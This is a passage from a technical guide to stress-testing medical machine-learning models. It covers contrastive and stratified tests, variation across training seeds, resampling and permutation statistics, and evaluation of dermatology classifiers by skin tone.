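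Newly collected data can also be confounded, because a new site usually has different patients as well as a different scanner. Stammel and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the largest subset of X-rays from the other scanner that had the same mix of pneumonia status and age groups as the original test set. This matching makes the comparison fairer but leaves less data. One matched set had 2,542 images, of which only 153 showed pneumonia.

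### Contrastive tests

A contrastive test scores a model on matched sets. Each set holds several versions of one input,

$$z_i = \big(T_1(x_i), T_2(x_i), \dots, T_k(x_i)\big)$$

and the score depends on how the model's outputs differ within each set. The clinic could pair every photograph with its darkened copy and count how often the model's decision changes. It could also photograph the same eyes with both cameras during one visit, which is slower but tests the real difference. If the requirement is about direction, as in the PSA example, the score can be the share of matched sets in which the outputs come out in the expected order.

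When the output should stay the same, a contrastive test needs no correct answers, so the clinic can use thousands of photographs that nobody has graded. The clinic does have grades for its 1,000 test photographs, and with these the test can reveal errors that cancel out in a shifted test. Suppose one of its models gives these results:

| | Right on the dark copy | Wrong on the dark copy |
|---|---|---|
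| **Right on the original** | 860 | 40 |
| **Wrong on the original** | 30 | 70 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, within the clinic's limit of 2 points. But the decision changes for 70 eyes, or 7%, and the requirement allows only 2%. In general, if a share $b$ of the decisions goes from right to wrong and a share $c$ from wrong to right, accuracy changes by $c - b$, while the share of changed decisions is $b + c$. A shifted test measures only $c - b$, which can be zero even if many decisions change.

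In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues tested a network that distinguished melanomas from moles about as well as dermatologists did, and found that its decision about a lesion often changed with the image. One of their test sets came from a teledermatology service, where clinics send photographs to a specialist, and included more than one photograph of 79 skin lesions. For 24 of these lesions, the network's decision depended on which photograph was used. Rotating or flipping the image, or adjusting its brightness or contrast, changed the decision for 16 of 101 lesions. Some decisions went from correct to wrong and others from wrong to correct.

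The predicted probabilities usually changed very little under these transformations, with a median change of 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1 across three test sets. But even a small change can push a lesion's predicted probability across the decision threshold if it was already close, so the results of a contrastive test can look quite different depending on whether it scores probabilities or decisions. It makes sense to report both. If doctors see only a "refer" or "don't refer" message, the change in decisions matters more.

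The number of transformed copies in each set also affects the result. Young and colleagues counted a lesion as inconsistent if the model's decision changed on any transformed copy. If each copy had a 2% chance of this, independently of the others, a set with one copy would be inconsistent 2% of the time and a set with ten copies 18% of the time. Inconsistency rates from tests with different numbers of copies are therefore not comparable.

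A contrastive test can also give a perfect score to a useless model, such as one that refers every patient and so never changes its decision. If a modification changes the true answer, the test penalizes a model that responds correctly. The clinic should therefore use contrastive results alongside accuracy and have a grader check some of the pairs.

### The kidney injury study

D'Amour and colleagues tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury with all these approaches. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that is common among hospital patients. Doctors diagnose it largely from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The model takes a patient's electronic record, arranged in six-hour blocks, and estimates the risk of kidney injury over the next 48 hours. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

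Hospital records reflect how the hospital works as well as the patient's health. Staff measure most patients' creatinine in the morning, along with a broad panel of routine blood tests. When doctors are worried about a patient, they often order extra measurements at other hours with a smaller panel. A model can therefore learn that a creatinine test at an unusual hour means higher risk, whatever the result. This works as long as the routine stays the same, but another hospital may have a different one. The stress test therefore required predictions to stay the same when the time of day or the accompanying blood tests changed.

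The researchers trained 15 recurrent networks, which process a record one block at a time and carry information from each block to the next. They tested three types of cell, the unit that carries this information, and trained five networks of each type with different random seeds. The networks' scores on ordinary test data ranged from 34.59 to 36.61.

The score was normalized PRAUC. Precision is the share of a model's warnings that are correct, recall is the share of actual cases it warns about, and PRAUC is the area under the curve that plots one against the other as the warning threshold varies. The normalization corrects for how common the condition is, which can differ between strata. Among the creatinine samples, the share with kidney injury ranged from 5.4% to 9.2% depending on the time of day. Suppose a model detects half of all cases and gives false alarms for 5% of the other samples.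 Its precision would be about 36% at the lower rate and 50% at the higher one, so without normalization, a test stratified by time of day would show a gap even though the model behaved the same way throughout.

The researchers created the first shifted test by moving all the events in each test record by a fixed number of hours. For the second, they also removed the blood tests not needed to diagnose kidney injury. The scores fell and varied more between networks. For predictions made between midnight and 6 a.m., the spread across networks was 1.21 on the original data, 1.64 after the time shift, and 1.96 after both changes.

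This increase of about 60% is much smaller than the twentyfold increase for some image corruptions, and part of the spread may come from the different cell types. To isolate the effect of the seed, the researchers took two networks with the same cell type, trained from different seeds, and compared their decisions before and after the changes. In this contrastive test, each matched set is one moment in one patient's record, before and after the change. One network withdrew 1,417 warnings and the other 1,560, but only 570 of these were at the same moments in the same records. Other decisions changed from no warning to a warning.

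The numbers of warnings the two networks withdrew differ by only about a tenth, so comparing the totals would make the networks look similar. But about 60% of the withdrawn warnings were withdrawn by only one network. A doctor using one network could miss a warning about a patient that the other would still have given, simply because the two were trained from different seeds.

The researchers point out that neither signal is purely operational. Kidney function varies over the day, and the other blood tests contain real information about a patient's health. A good model might therefore use both, and removing the blood tests could lower its score only because it takes away useful evidence. Shifting the recorded times can also create records that no hospital would produce, such as a full routine panel at midnight. These points weaken the claim that a network is wrong to rely on such signals,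 but they do not explain why two networks from the same pipeline relied on them to different degrees.

### What counts as a stress test

*Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers don't agree on what stress testing covers, then describes the same three kinds of test as D'Amour and colleagues. The paper treats stress testing as one of eight topics to evaluate before a system enters a clinic, separate from robustness and calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, its 90%-confidence predictions are right 90% of the time.

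Young and colleagues use "stress test" more broadly, to include calibration. On the teledermatology images, their network's confidence implied that it would be right 90.7% of the time, but it was right 77.2% of the time. They also showed it two kinds of skin growth that were absent from its training data, and its confidence that these were melanomas was about as high as it was for real melanomas. This test doesn't fit the three definitions well, because the network could only answer "melanoma" or "mole", and both answers were wrong. *The quest for the reliability of machine learning models in binary classification* describes stress tests even more loosely, as a series of tests run before a model goes into use to find gaps in what it has learned.

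The broader definitions are useful for finding weaknesses, whether or not the pipeline is underspecified. Young and colleagues give detailed results for one representative network and report that their others behaved similarly. This suggests that the weaknesses were common to their approach, but they didn't retrain the same pipeline many times to measure how much its models differ. A report that a model "passed stress testing" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the requirement, the test data, and the number of training runs.

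### Covering the ways a model can fail

Each stress test checks one requirement, and models that pass it may still differ on another. D'Amour and colleagues found that scores on different stress tests were often weakly correlated, including in language tasks. They therefore treat coverage, or how many of the important failure modes the tests would detect, as a separate problem.

A model that performs well on data from another source may still handle simple changes to its images badly. *New study questions reliability of bone age AI*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, covers a model that estimates the maturity of a child's skeleton from X-rays. The model's average error on an external dataset was not significantly different from its error on internal images, which suggested that it generalized well. The researchers then transformed the images, for example by changing the contrast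 or resolution, inverting the pixels, or adding the standard marker for the side of the body shown. The model's errors grew significantly, and more of them were large enough to change the diagnosis.

Combining a shifted test with a stratified one can reveal more than either alone. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* (2022) tested a previously validated ensemble on 37,317 breast screening examinations from a more diverse population than in earlier tests, and the ensemble did worse. Combining its output with a radiologist's assessment brought overall performance to about the radiologist's level. But that average did not show that results were still worse for some groups, particularly Hispanic women and women who had already had breast cancer.

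Testing every combination of conditions is not practical. If the clinic varied brightness, sharpness, colour, age group and stage of disease at three levels each, it would have 243 combinations, with about four of its 1,000 test photographs for each. It has to choose which conditions to test. One way is to list what could change at each step from the patient through the camera and its operator to the software, and start with the changes that are most likely or would do the most harm. The clinic should also test a few pairs of conditions that often occur together, such as a dark photograph and an eye with a cataract, since a model may cope with either condition separately and fail when both are present.

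## Separating real differences between models from chance

Equally good models will usually get different scores on a finite test, and the scores tend to be further apart when the test is smaller. Stratified tests are especially prone to these chance differences because some subgroups contain only about a hundred examples. Before concluding that a pipeline is underspecified, an engineer has to estimate how much spread chance alone would produce.

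### Why small subgroups show more spread

Suppose that, for any two of the clinic's models, exactly one is right on 15% of the photographs. If the models are equally good, each of these photographs is as likely to favour one as the other. A subgroup of 109 photographs contains about 16 such photographs. Chance could easily split them 11–5, which would put one model 5.5 percentage points ahead in accuracy. A subgroup of 2,619 contains about 393. The lead from chance there is usually more photographs, but a much smaller share of the subgroup.

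The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two models is $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of shared examples and $d$ is the share of them that exactly one of the models gets right. The same formula set the tolerance for equal accuracy. The scores of equally good models have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2n}$. The table gives both values for $d$ = 15%, along with the expected gap between the best and worst of ten equally good models, which is about 3.1 standard deviations.

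| Examples in the subgroup | Standard error of the difference between two models | Standard deviation across models | Expected gap between the best and worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 3.7 points | 2.6 points | 8.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points | 1.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 2,619 | 0.76 points | 0.54 points | 1.6 points |

The calculation is paired because both models are tested on the same photographs. Treating the two scores as independent would exaggerate the noise, since both models tend to fail on the same hard photographs. For two models with 80% accuracy on 109 photographs, assuming independence gives a standard error of 5.4 points instead of 3.7. The engineer should also measure $d$ within each subgroup, since models usually disagree more where they make more mistakes.

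The same formula makes it possible to subtract the noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, proves that the spread of test scores across runs overstates, on average, the spread in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of examples from the same source. He also gives an unbiased correction. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, the correction amounts to

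$$\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 \approx s^2 - \frac{d}{2n}$$

where $d$ is the average over all pairs of runs. Suppose ten models have a measured spread of 2.0 points on a subgroup of 500 photographs. If $d$ is 15%, chance accounts for 1.2 points, which leaves a true spread of about 1.6 points. The estimate is rough, because a variance measured from ten runs has a relative error of nearly 50%. It can even come out negative, which means that the test cannot detect any true spread.

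Jordan trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Scores on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, which fell to 0.033 after correcting for chance. As a check, he split the test images into halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so picking the best-scoring seed would have gained almost nothing.

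The correction can also confirm that a spread is real. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a task with pairs of sentences. The correction reduced the spread from 0.80 points to 0.21 for the smaller model, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger one, so nearly all the larger model's variation was real. Across 1,000 copies of an ImageNet classifier, the corrected spread was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation images and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. With a spread of 0.257, most groups of 50 runs would contain a pair more than a point apart. Jordan does not know why true differences appear when the data shift.

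### Resampling test examples and training runs

Engineers often use a bootstrap to put an error bar on a score. They draw $n$ examples at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recompute the score, and do this thousands of times. The error bar spans the middle 95% of the resulting scores. Because the trained models stay fixed, it measures only sampling noise and not how the score would change if the engineers trained the models again.

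Training each model with only one random seed can make chance variation look like a real difference. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new training data to fix an apparent loss of accuracy. Then they retrained one configuration with three seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had been trying to explain. The usual sampling error for a test of that size was ±3.4 points. Two of the three runs nearly tied, so the spread may reflect an occasional bad run more than steady variation.

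In a gaze experiment scored in degrees, *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) reported an interval of ±0.58° based on variation between runs, about six times as wide as the bootstrap interval of ±0.10°. In another comparison, with three runs, the bootstrap interval excluded zero, but the test based on runs was far from significant. With five runs, neither method showed a difference.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds a term for the variance between seeds to its bootstrap. It estimates the term from configurations trained several times and applies it to those trained once. This works only if the two groups vary by similar amounts between seeds. *LLM Router* (2026) reports a standard deviation over ten seeds separately from a bootstrap interval over the test questions.

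Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, combine them in one procedure, the Multi-Bootstrap:

1. Draw as many training seeds as there are runs, at random and allowing repeats.
2. Draw a new test set of the original size in the same way.
3. Average the scores of the drawn runs on the drawn examples.
4. Repeat many times and take the interval from the results.

When two variants start from the same pretrained models, the comparison is paired, so each resample uses the same seeds for both. Otherwise, the method assumes that the errors of the two averages are uncorrelated. With very few runs, the interval will be too narrow because resampling understates the variance between runs, by a third on average when there are three.

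The right interval depends on the question. If the clinic has already chosen two trained models and wants to know which is better, it should hold them fixed and resample the photographs. If it wants to know which pipeline is better, or how well its next retrained model will do, it has to account for variation across both photographs and training runs.

Sampling noise can be larger than the difference between models. Liu and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Dermoscopic Lesion Segmentation via Multi-Directional State-Space Modeling and Frequency-Aware Boundary Refinement*, built a network that outlines skin lesions. They scored it with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the predicted and true areas coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. In a single run on 400 test images, it beat the two strongest existing networks, U-Net and Att-UNet, by 0.0021. When they retrained all three networks with three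 seeds, the new one came first with only one seed, fell behind Att-UNet with another, and fell behind both with the third.

Its average lead over U-Net shrank to 0.0010, about the size of the standard deviation between its own runs (0.0011). A paired bootstrap over the images, with each image's score averaged over the three seeds, gave an interval for the lead of −0.0054 to +0.0070. The choice of test images added much more uncertainty than the choice of seed, so more training runs would not have helped much. Excluding a lead of zero would take a test set about 40 times larger, or some 16,000 images.

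Liu and Xu also tried two other random splits of the data into training and test sets. All three networks scored 0.010 to 0.025 lower on the new splits. The new network still ranked first on both, but one run per split is weak evidence that it is better.

### The permutation test for strata

A clinic that finds a wide spread in one subgroup can check whether the subgroup's size explains it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* uses a permutation test for this, which works as follows:

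1. Make a table with a row for each test example and a column for each model, and enter 1 where the model is right and 0 where it is wrong.
2. Compute each model's accuracy in the subgroup, and then the variance of these accuracies across the models.
3. Shuffle the subgroup labels across the rows. Each subgroup keeps its size but now contains random examples.
4. Recompute the variance across models for the shuffled subgroup.
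5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 10,000.
6. Count the shuffles in which the variance was at least as large as the original one. Add one to this count and divide by the number of shuffles plus one to get the p-value.

A small p-value means that random subgroups of the same size rarely show this much spread. It does not give the probability that the models are equally good or the size of the differences between them, so the clinic should also report the corrected spread.

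A large p-value doesn't show that the models are alike. With ten models, 109 examples and $d$ = 15%, the test would miss a true spread of 2.7 points about half the time. That spread would typically put the best and worst models 8 points apart. The test also compares the subgroup with the rest of the test set. If some models were worse by the same amount everywhere, the same differences would appear in the random subgroups, and the p-value could be large even though the differences were real.

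A p-value can also be small when the models are equally good. Suppose dark photographs are harder for the models, which disagree about 30% of them, compared with 15% of all photographs. Chance alone then produces twice the variance found in the shuffled subgroups. With ten equally good models, the p-value would fall below 0.05 about half the time.

Another permutation test, which D'Amour and colleagues applied to ObjectNet, avoids this problem if the clinic runs it within the subgroup. For each photograph, the clinic keeps the number of models that got it wrong but shuffles which ones did. This preserves the difficulty of every photograph and removes any consistent difference between models. If the original variance in accuracy between models is unusually large compared with the shuffled results, some models are probably better on this subgroup than others.

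### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

When a pipeline has two training stages, either can cause variation in the results. An engineer can separate the two effects by pretraining several models with different seeds and fine-tuning each of them several times. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned each of five pretrained copies of BERT with 20 different seeds, which gave 100 models. Statisticians call this design nested because each fine-tuning run belongs to one pretrained model.

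Let there be $g$ pretrained models with $m$ fine-tuning runs each. Let $y_{ij}$ be the score of run $j$ from pretrained model $i$, $\bar y_i$ the average for that model, and $\bar y$ the overall average. The analysis of variance compares two quantities:

$$MS_{\text{between}} = \frac{m\sum_i(\bar y_i-\bar y)^2}{g-1}, \qquad MS_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j (y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2}{g(m-1)}$$

The statistic $F$ is $MS_{\text{between}}$ divided by $MS_{\text{within}}$. If the pretraining seed has no effect, both estimate the variance between fine-tuning runs, so $F$ is close to 1. If the seed has an effect, $MS_{\text{between}}$ is larger and $F$ rises.

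D'Amour and colleagues define $F$ this way in their text, but their table captions give the inverse, the ratio of within-pretraining to between-pretraining variance. The text must be right, because most of their values for BERT are far above 1, which under the captions' definition would mean that the pretraining seed hardly mattered. They also warn that the assumptions behind an $F$-test probably don't hold here, and offer the p-values only to give a sense of scale.

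A large $F$ does not mean that pretraining causes most of the spread, because $F$ also grows with $m$. The share of the variance that comes from pretraining is

$$\frac{F-1}{F-1+m}$$

With 20 fine-tuning runs per pretrained model, an $F$ of 5 means that pretraining accounts for about 17% of the variance. The two stages contribute equally to the variance only when $F$ reaches 21. With only five pretraining seeds, the estimate is uncertain no matter how many times the engineer repeats the fine-tuning.

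The same calculation applies to image generators, where chance affects both training and the images drawn from the finished model. *The FID Lottery* trained 25 copies of a generator with different seeds and computed each copy's FID score ten times, on newly drawn images each time. The copies' average scores ranged from 33.75 to 35.42. The standard deviation was 0.438 between copies and 0.137 between repeated draws from the same copy, so retraining changed the score 3.2 times as much as redrawing the images. In the nested design, $F$ is about 100 and training accounts for about 90% of the variance of a single score.

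An error bar from repeated draws would therefore leave out most of the uncertainty. Drawing ten times as many sets of images from one copy would make that copy's score more precise but would not show what another copy would score. In a control experiment, the researchers retrained the generator 24 times with all the seeds fixed, so only the hardware's rounding differed. The spread between copies fell to 0.047, less than the spread from redrawing images, so hardware was not an important source of variation here.

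Across four model sizes and a wide range of training lengths, the spread between copies stayed at about 1% to 2% of the average score. *The FID Lottery* advises treating any gap below about 2% as inconclusive. The 2% threshold comes from one family of generators trained on one dataset, so other models may need a different one.

### Testing many subgroups

If a clinic tests enough subgroups, some will look unusual by chance. If the models are equally good, each test at a threshold of 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Across 20 independent subgroups, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Scoring each subgroup by three measures and under two kinds of image damage makes 120 tests, which would produce about six false alarms on average.

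The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a p-value has to fall below 0.0025. Equivalently, the clinic can multiply each p-value by the number of tests. The smallest of the four skin-type p-values in D'Amour and colleagues' dermatology study, 0.03, would become 0.12. The Holm method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value, a slightly looser one to the next, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that fails.

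These corrections make it harder to detect differences in small subgroups, where the test is already weak. If the clinic only wants a list of subgroups to investigate, it can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups it flags. This allows a few false alarms but misses fewer real problems.

The permutation test can also correct for the number of subgroups. After each shuffle, the clinic computes the variance across models in every subgroup, divides it by that subgroup's average variance over all shuffles, and records the largest ratio. It then compares each subgroup's actual ratio with these largest ratios. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this accounts for overlap between subgroups, such as older patients and patients with cataracts.

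Comparing models after seeing their scores creates the same problem. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the best and worst are the pair most likely to differ by chance. Even if all ten were equally good, the expected gap between the best and worst on 109 photographs with $d$ = 15% would be 8.1 points. That is more than two standard errors of the difference between two models, so the gap would often be significant in a paired test. The clinic should choose its comparisons before it sees the results, or use a test that covers all the models at once.

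Testing on fresh data is the clearest way to tell whether a difference between models is real. If the clinic flags dark photographs of older patients using one half of its test set, it can score the same models on such photographs in the other half, or on newly collected ones. A model that did badly by luck will probably score closer to the average the second time, while one that handles such photographs badly will do badly again.

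## Testing dermatology classifiers by skin tone

A dermatology classifier takes a photograph of skin and either names the likely condition or predicts whether a growth is cancerous. Most collections used to train these models contain far more light skin than dark, so engineers often run a stratified test, scoring the model separately for each skin tone. For years they had little data for this. *Evaluating DNNs in Dermatology with the Fitzpatrick 17k dataset* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2021) listed ten public image collections, including three releases of the widely used ISIC archive, and none had skin-type labels.

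### Measuring skin tone

Most tests use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The scale describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, so it measures colour only indirectly. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) note in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* that a person who tans gets darker but keeps the same type. The first version had no categories for darker skin, and critics say the scale still divides light skin more finely than dark. A test group for types V and VI may therefore cover a wide range of tones, and its average accuracy can hide a failure on the darkest. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) found a similar problem within the largest group, where people with less common tones risked lower accuracy.

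The people who assign skin type labels differ between datasets. For Fitzpatrick17k, a large collection of clinical photographs, two to five annotators from Scale AI agreed on a skin type for each image, according to *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022). They were not dermatologists and saw only the photographs. For Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), two board-certified dermatologists determined the skin type using in-person visits.

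Raters often disagree about a person's exact skin tone. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) cites dermatology studies in which raters agreed less than 40% of the time on scales of six to eight tones. Its own annotators used the Monk scale, which has ten tones and describes colour directly. On non-clinical photographs, they chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one step 88% of the time. Raters therefore put people in roughly the same order but draw the boundaries between tones differently. If the tones are merged into three broad groups, a one-step error changes the group only for photographs next to a boundary. Judging colour from a picture is still difficult with the Monk scale, and *Skin Deep* (2023) found that skin-tone labels were sensitive to the type of image.

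Software can estimate skin tone from the pixels instead. The usual measure is the individual typology angle,

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

where $L^*$ is the lightness of healthy skin from 0 to 100 and $b^*$ is its position between blue and yellow. Skin with $L^* = 65$ and $b^* = 15$ has an angle of 45°, which is light. If a shadow lowers $L^*$ to 55, the angle falls to 18°, and common thresholds class anything up to 28° as dark. *CAMEO* (2026) abandoned the measure for this reason. When the researchers looked at the images that it had classed as dark, many were dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion's own pigment.

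Which group appears worst served can depend on how the angle is estimated. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) applied three estimation methods to the same model and test images. With the first, accuracy fell from type 1 to type 4. With the second, it was lowest at both ends of the scale. With the third, it was lowest for the lightest skin and seemed to rise as skin got darker.

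The measured gap between skin tones also depends on the number of groups. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) reports that every gap it measured was larger with six skin-tone groups than with three. The increases ranged from 2 to 13 percentage points on one dataset, and on another the gap in one score grew by 33 to 42 points. Some of this increase is due to chance. If a model is equally accurate on all skin tones, splitting three equal groups into six makes each group's score noisier by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The best and worst scores are also picked from more groups, so the expected gap from chance roughly doubles. Engineers should therefore choose the groups before they score any model.

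### Separating skin tone from disease and image source

Accuracy can differ between skin types because the photographs of each type show different diseases or come from different places. For example, *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) combined 754 psoriasis images from six collections, including a Brazilian and a Greek atlas. If most images of one skin type come from one atlas, the atlas's cameras and lighting affect that type's score.

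One remedy is to standardize the mix of diseases. The engineer computes the accuracy $a_{s,c}$ for each skin type $s$ and condition $c$, then averages over conditions with the same weights $w_c$ for every skin type:

$$A_s = \sum_c w_c\, a_{s,c}$$

Standardizing the disease mix across skin types requires enough photographs of every condition in every skin type. A similar calculation can standardize the image source.

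Disease mix may affect accuracy more than skin tone does. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) trained a network on skin cancer images, then fitted a simple classifier to its internal features for each test. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, was 0.62 on familiar cancer images and 0.21 on a collection of mostly other conditions, such as eczema and infections. On DDI, where diagnoses are broadly similar across skin tones, the gap between the best and worst tone groups was only 0.14. Across the four models they tested, this gap ranged from 0.10 to 0.18, and the worst group was the lightest for one model and the darkest for another.

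Both results are hard to interpret. The cancer images came largely from a dermoscope, a lighted magnifier that doctors hold against the skin, while members of the public supplied the other photographs after seeing search advertisements. The fall to 0.21 therefore includes the effect of a different kind of picture. The tone comparison used only 55 to 77 test images per group. If every group had 65 images, 17 of them malignant, and a true balanced accuracy of 0.65, the expected gap between the best and worst groups would still be about 0.11 by chance. The confidence intervals for the gaps all excluded zero, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because a best-minus-worst gap can't be negative.

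In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a model on 2,500 new cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Kunwor and colleagues, its errors also varied more with the type of condition than with patients' demographics.

### The main test sets

Three public collections show how size, skin-type labels and confirmed diagnoses trade off against one another.

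| Test set | Images | Skin-type labels | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,577 | Six types, from annotators who were not dermatologists | 114, without biopsy confirmation |
| DDI | 656 | Three groups, from two dermatologists | 78, all confirmed by biopsy |
| SCIN (Skin Condition Image Network) | 6,517 after cleaning | Many tones, in unequal numbers | Mostly not cancer |

Fitzpatrick17k is large but needs cleaning, and *FEDD* (2023) counts 3.6 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin in it. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) used an independent audit to remove duplicates, which left 11,394 images. Duplicates make a test set look larger than it is, and they inflate the model's score if one copy is in the training data and the other in the test data. Dermatologists who checked a sample of 504 images judged 3.4% of the diagnosis labels wrong, while *FEDD*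 puts the label noise above 30%. The higher figure probably includes photographs that don't show enough to settle the diagnosis.

DDI has more reliable labels but is small. Of its 656 images, 208 show skin types I–II, 241 show types III–IV and 207 show types V–VI, according to *DDI-CoCo* (2024). Only 171 show malignant lesions. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), which introduced DDI, found that existing models did worse on it than on their original test sets. Newer collections, such as PASSION from sub-Saharan Africa and DermaCon-IN from India, add patients from other regions.

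Classifiers don't consistently do worst on any one skin type in these sets. *FairDisCo* (2022) found no clear pattern across skin types in Fitzpatrick17k. On a subset of the same collection, *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that its own model did worst on type I, at 41.4%, while two competing models did worst on type VI, at 28.1% and 9.8%. Those models differ in design and training data, so measuring how much of the pattern depends on the random seed would require retraining the same model with different seeds.

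### The ten-model study

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned Inception-V4, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, ten times to classify skin conditions from clinical photographs. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the fine-tuned layers. The researchers then measured top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the model's first choice was correct, within each Fitzpatrick skin type.

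Accuracy varied more between models within individual skin types than on the whole test set, especially for types II and IV. To check whether small sample sizes explained this, the researchers used the permutation test that shuffles skin-type labels across photographs. The table gives the sample sizes and p-values. Its last column, which is not from the study, gives the calculated accuracy gap expected between the best and worst of ten equally good models if any two of them differ in correctness on 15% of photographs.

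| Fitzpatrick type | Photographs | p-value | Best-to-worst gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 | 4.0 points |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 | 1.6 points |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 | 3.0 points |
| V | 109 | 0.42 | 8.1 points |

Only type IV shows more variation than random groups of the same size usually would. The evidence is moderate at best, because the result is not significant after correcting for the four tests. The p-value could also be low because the type IV photographs were harder for all the models. The researchers call the results exploratory.

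A p-value of 0.03 with ten models corresponds to a variance roughly twice that of the random groups. At a 15% disagreement rate, the true run-to-run standard deviation on type IV would be about 1 percentage point, and the best and worst of ten runs would typically differ by about 3 points. This rough estimate suggests a modest effect.

The variation for type II is consistent with chance, and the researchers expected little excess variation for type III because it makes up almost two thirds of the test set. The result for type V is nearly uninformative because it is based on only 109 photographs. The four groups include all but about 110 of the roughly 4,070 test photographs, so the study provides almost no evidence about type VI.

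The test measured how much accuracy varied between runs, not whether it was lower for type IV skin, so it doesn't show that the model is biased against that type. D'Amour and colleagues note that some of the ten models would appear to have larger disparities than others on this test set, although all ten came from the same pipeline. A hospital that trained only one of them would report that model's disparity as if it were typical of the pipeline.

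### Gaps across repeated training runs

Few published dermatology studies retrain a model many times and report the performance gap between skin types for each run. Lockfisch and colleagues describe systematic studies of conflicting predictions in medicine as scarce, and their own 50-run experiments covered five image types but no skin photographs.

Young and colleagues found that rotating or brightening photographs could change a model's melanoma decisions, but they had too few patients with darker skin to test for differences by skin tone. They trained their four main models on different selections of images, so differences between the models would not show the effect of the seed alone. Training already included the kinds of changes they tested, so including a transformation in training did not guarantee stable decisions.

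Shah and colleagues trained the DenseNet-161 network to separate benign from malignant lesions, using 165 photographs balanced across three skin-type groups. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different seeds and data splits. The test set had 50 photographs per group. They measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

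| Skin types | Average AUC | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| III–IV | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| V–VI | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The models did best on the darkest skin, where their average score was 0.10 higher than on the lightest, but a clinic would use the model from only one run. If the scores for the two groups varied independently, the gap would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.03^2} = 0.05$ across runs, and most runs would show a gap between 0 and 0.20. The scores may well rise and fall together, which would narrow that range, but we can't tell from the published averages whether they do.

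An engineer can avoid the problem by computing the gap separately for each run and reporting its average and standard deviation. The average reflects the disparity that remains after retraining, and the standard deviation, after subtracting sampling noise, shows how much the gap depends on the run. It is better to name the two groups in advance, because choosing the best and worst groups in each run inflates the average, as different groups can come last by chance.

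### How many photographs each skin type needs

Suppose an engineer wants to detect a true accuracy gap of 5 percentage points between two runs on one skin type. The standard error of the difference is again $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the share of the $n$ photographs that exactly one of the two runs gets right.

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true gap $\delta$ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so

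$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n = \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}$$

With $d$ = 15% and $\delta$ = 5 points, the test needs about 470 photographs of that skin type ($7.84 \times 0.15 / 0.0025$). If the runs differ in correctness on 30% of photographs, as they might on a harder group, the number doubles to about 940. Testing all six Fitzpatrick types with a Bonferroni correction raises the 470 to about 730 per type.

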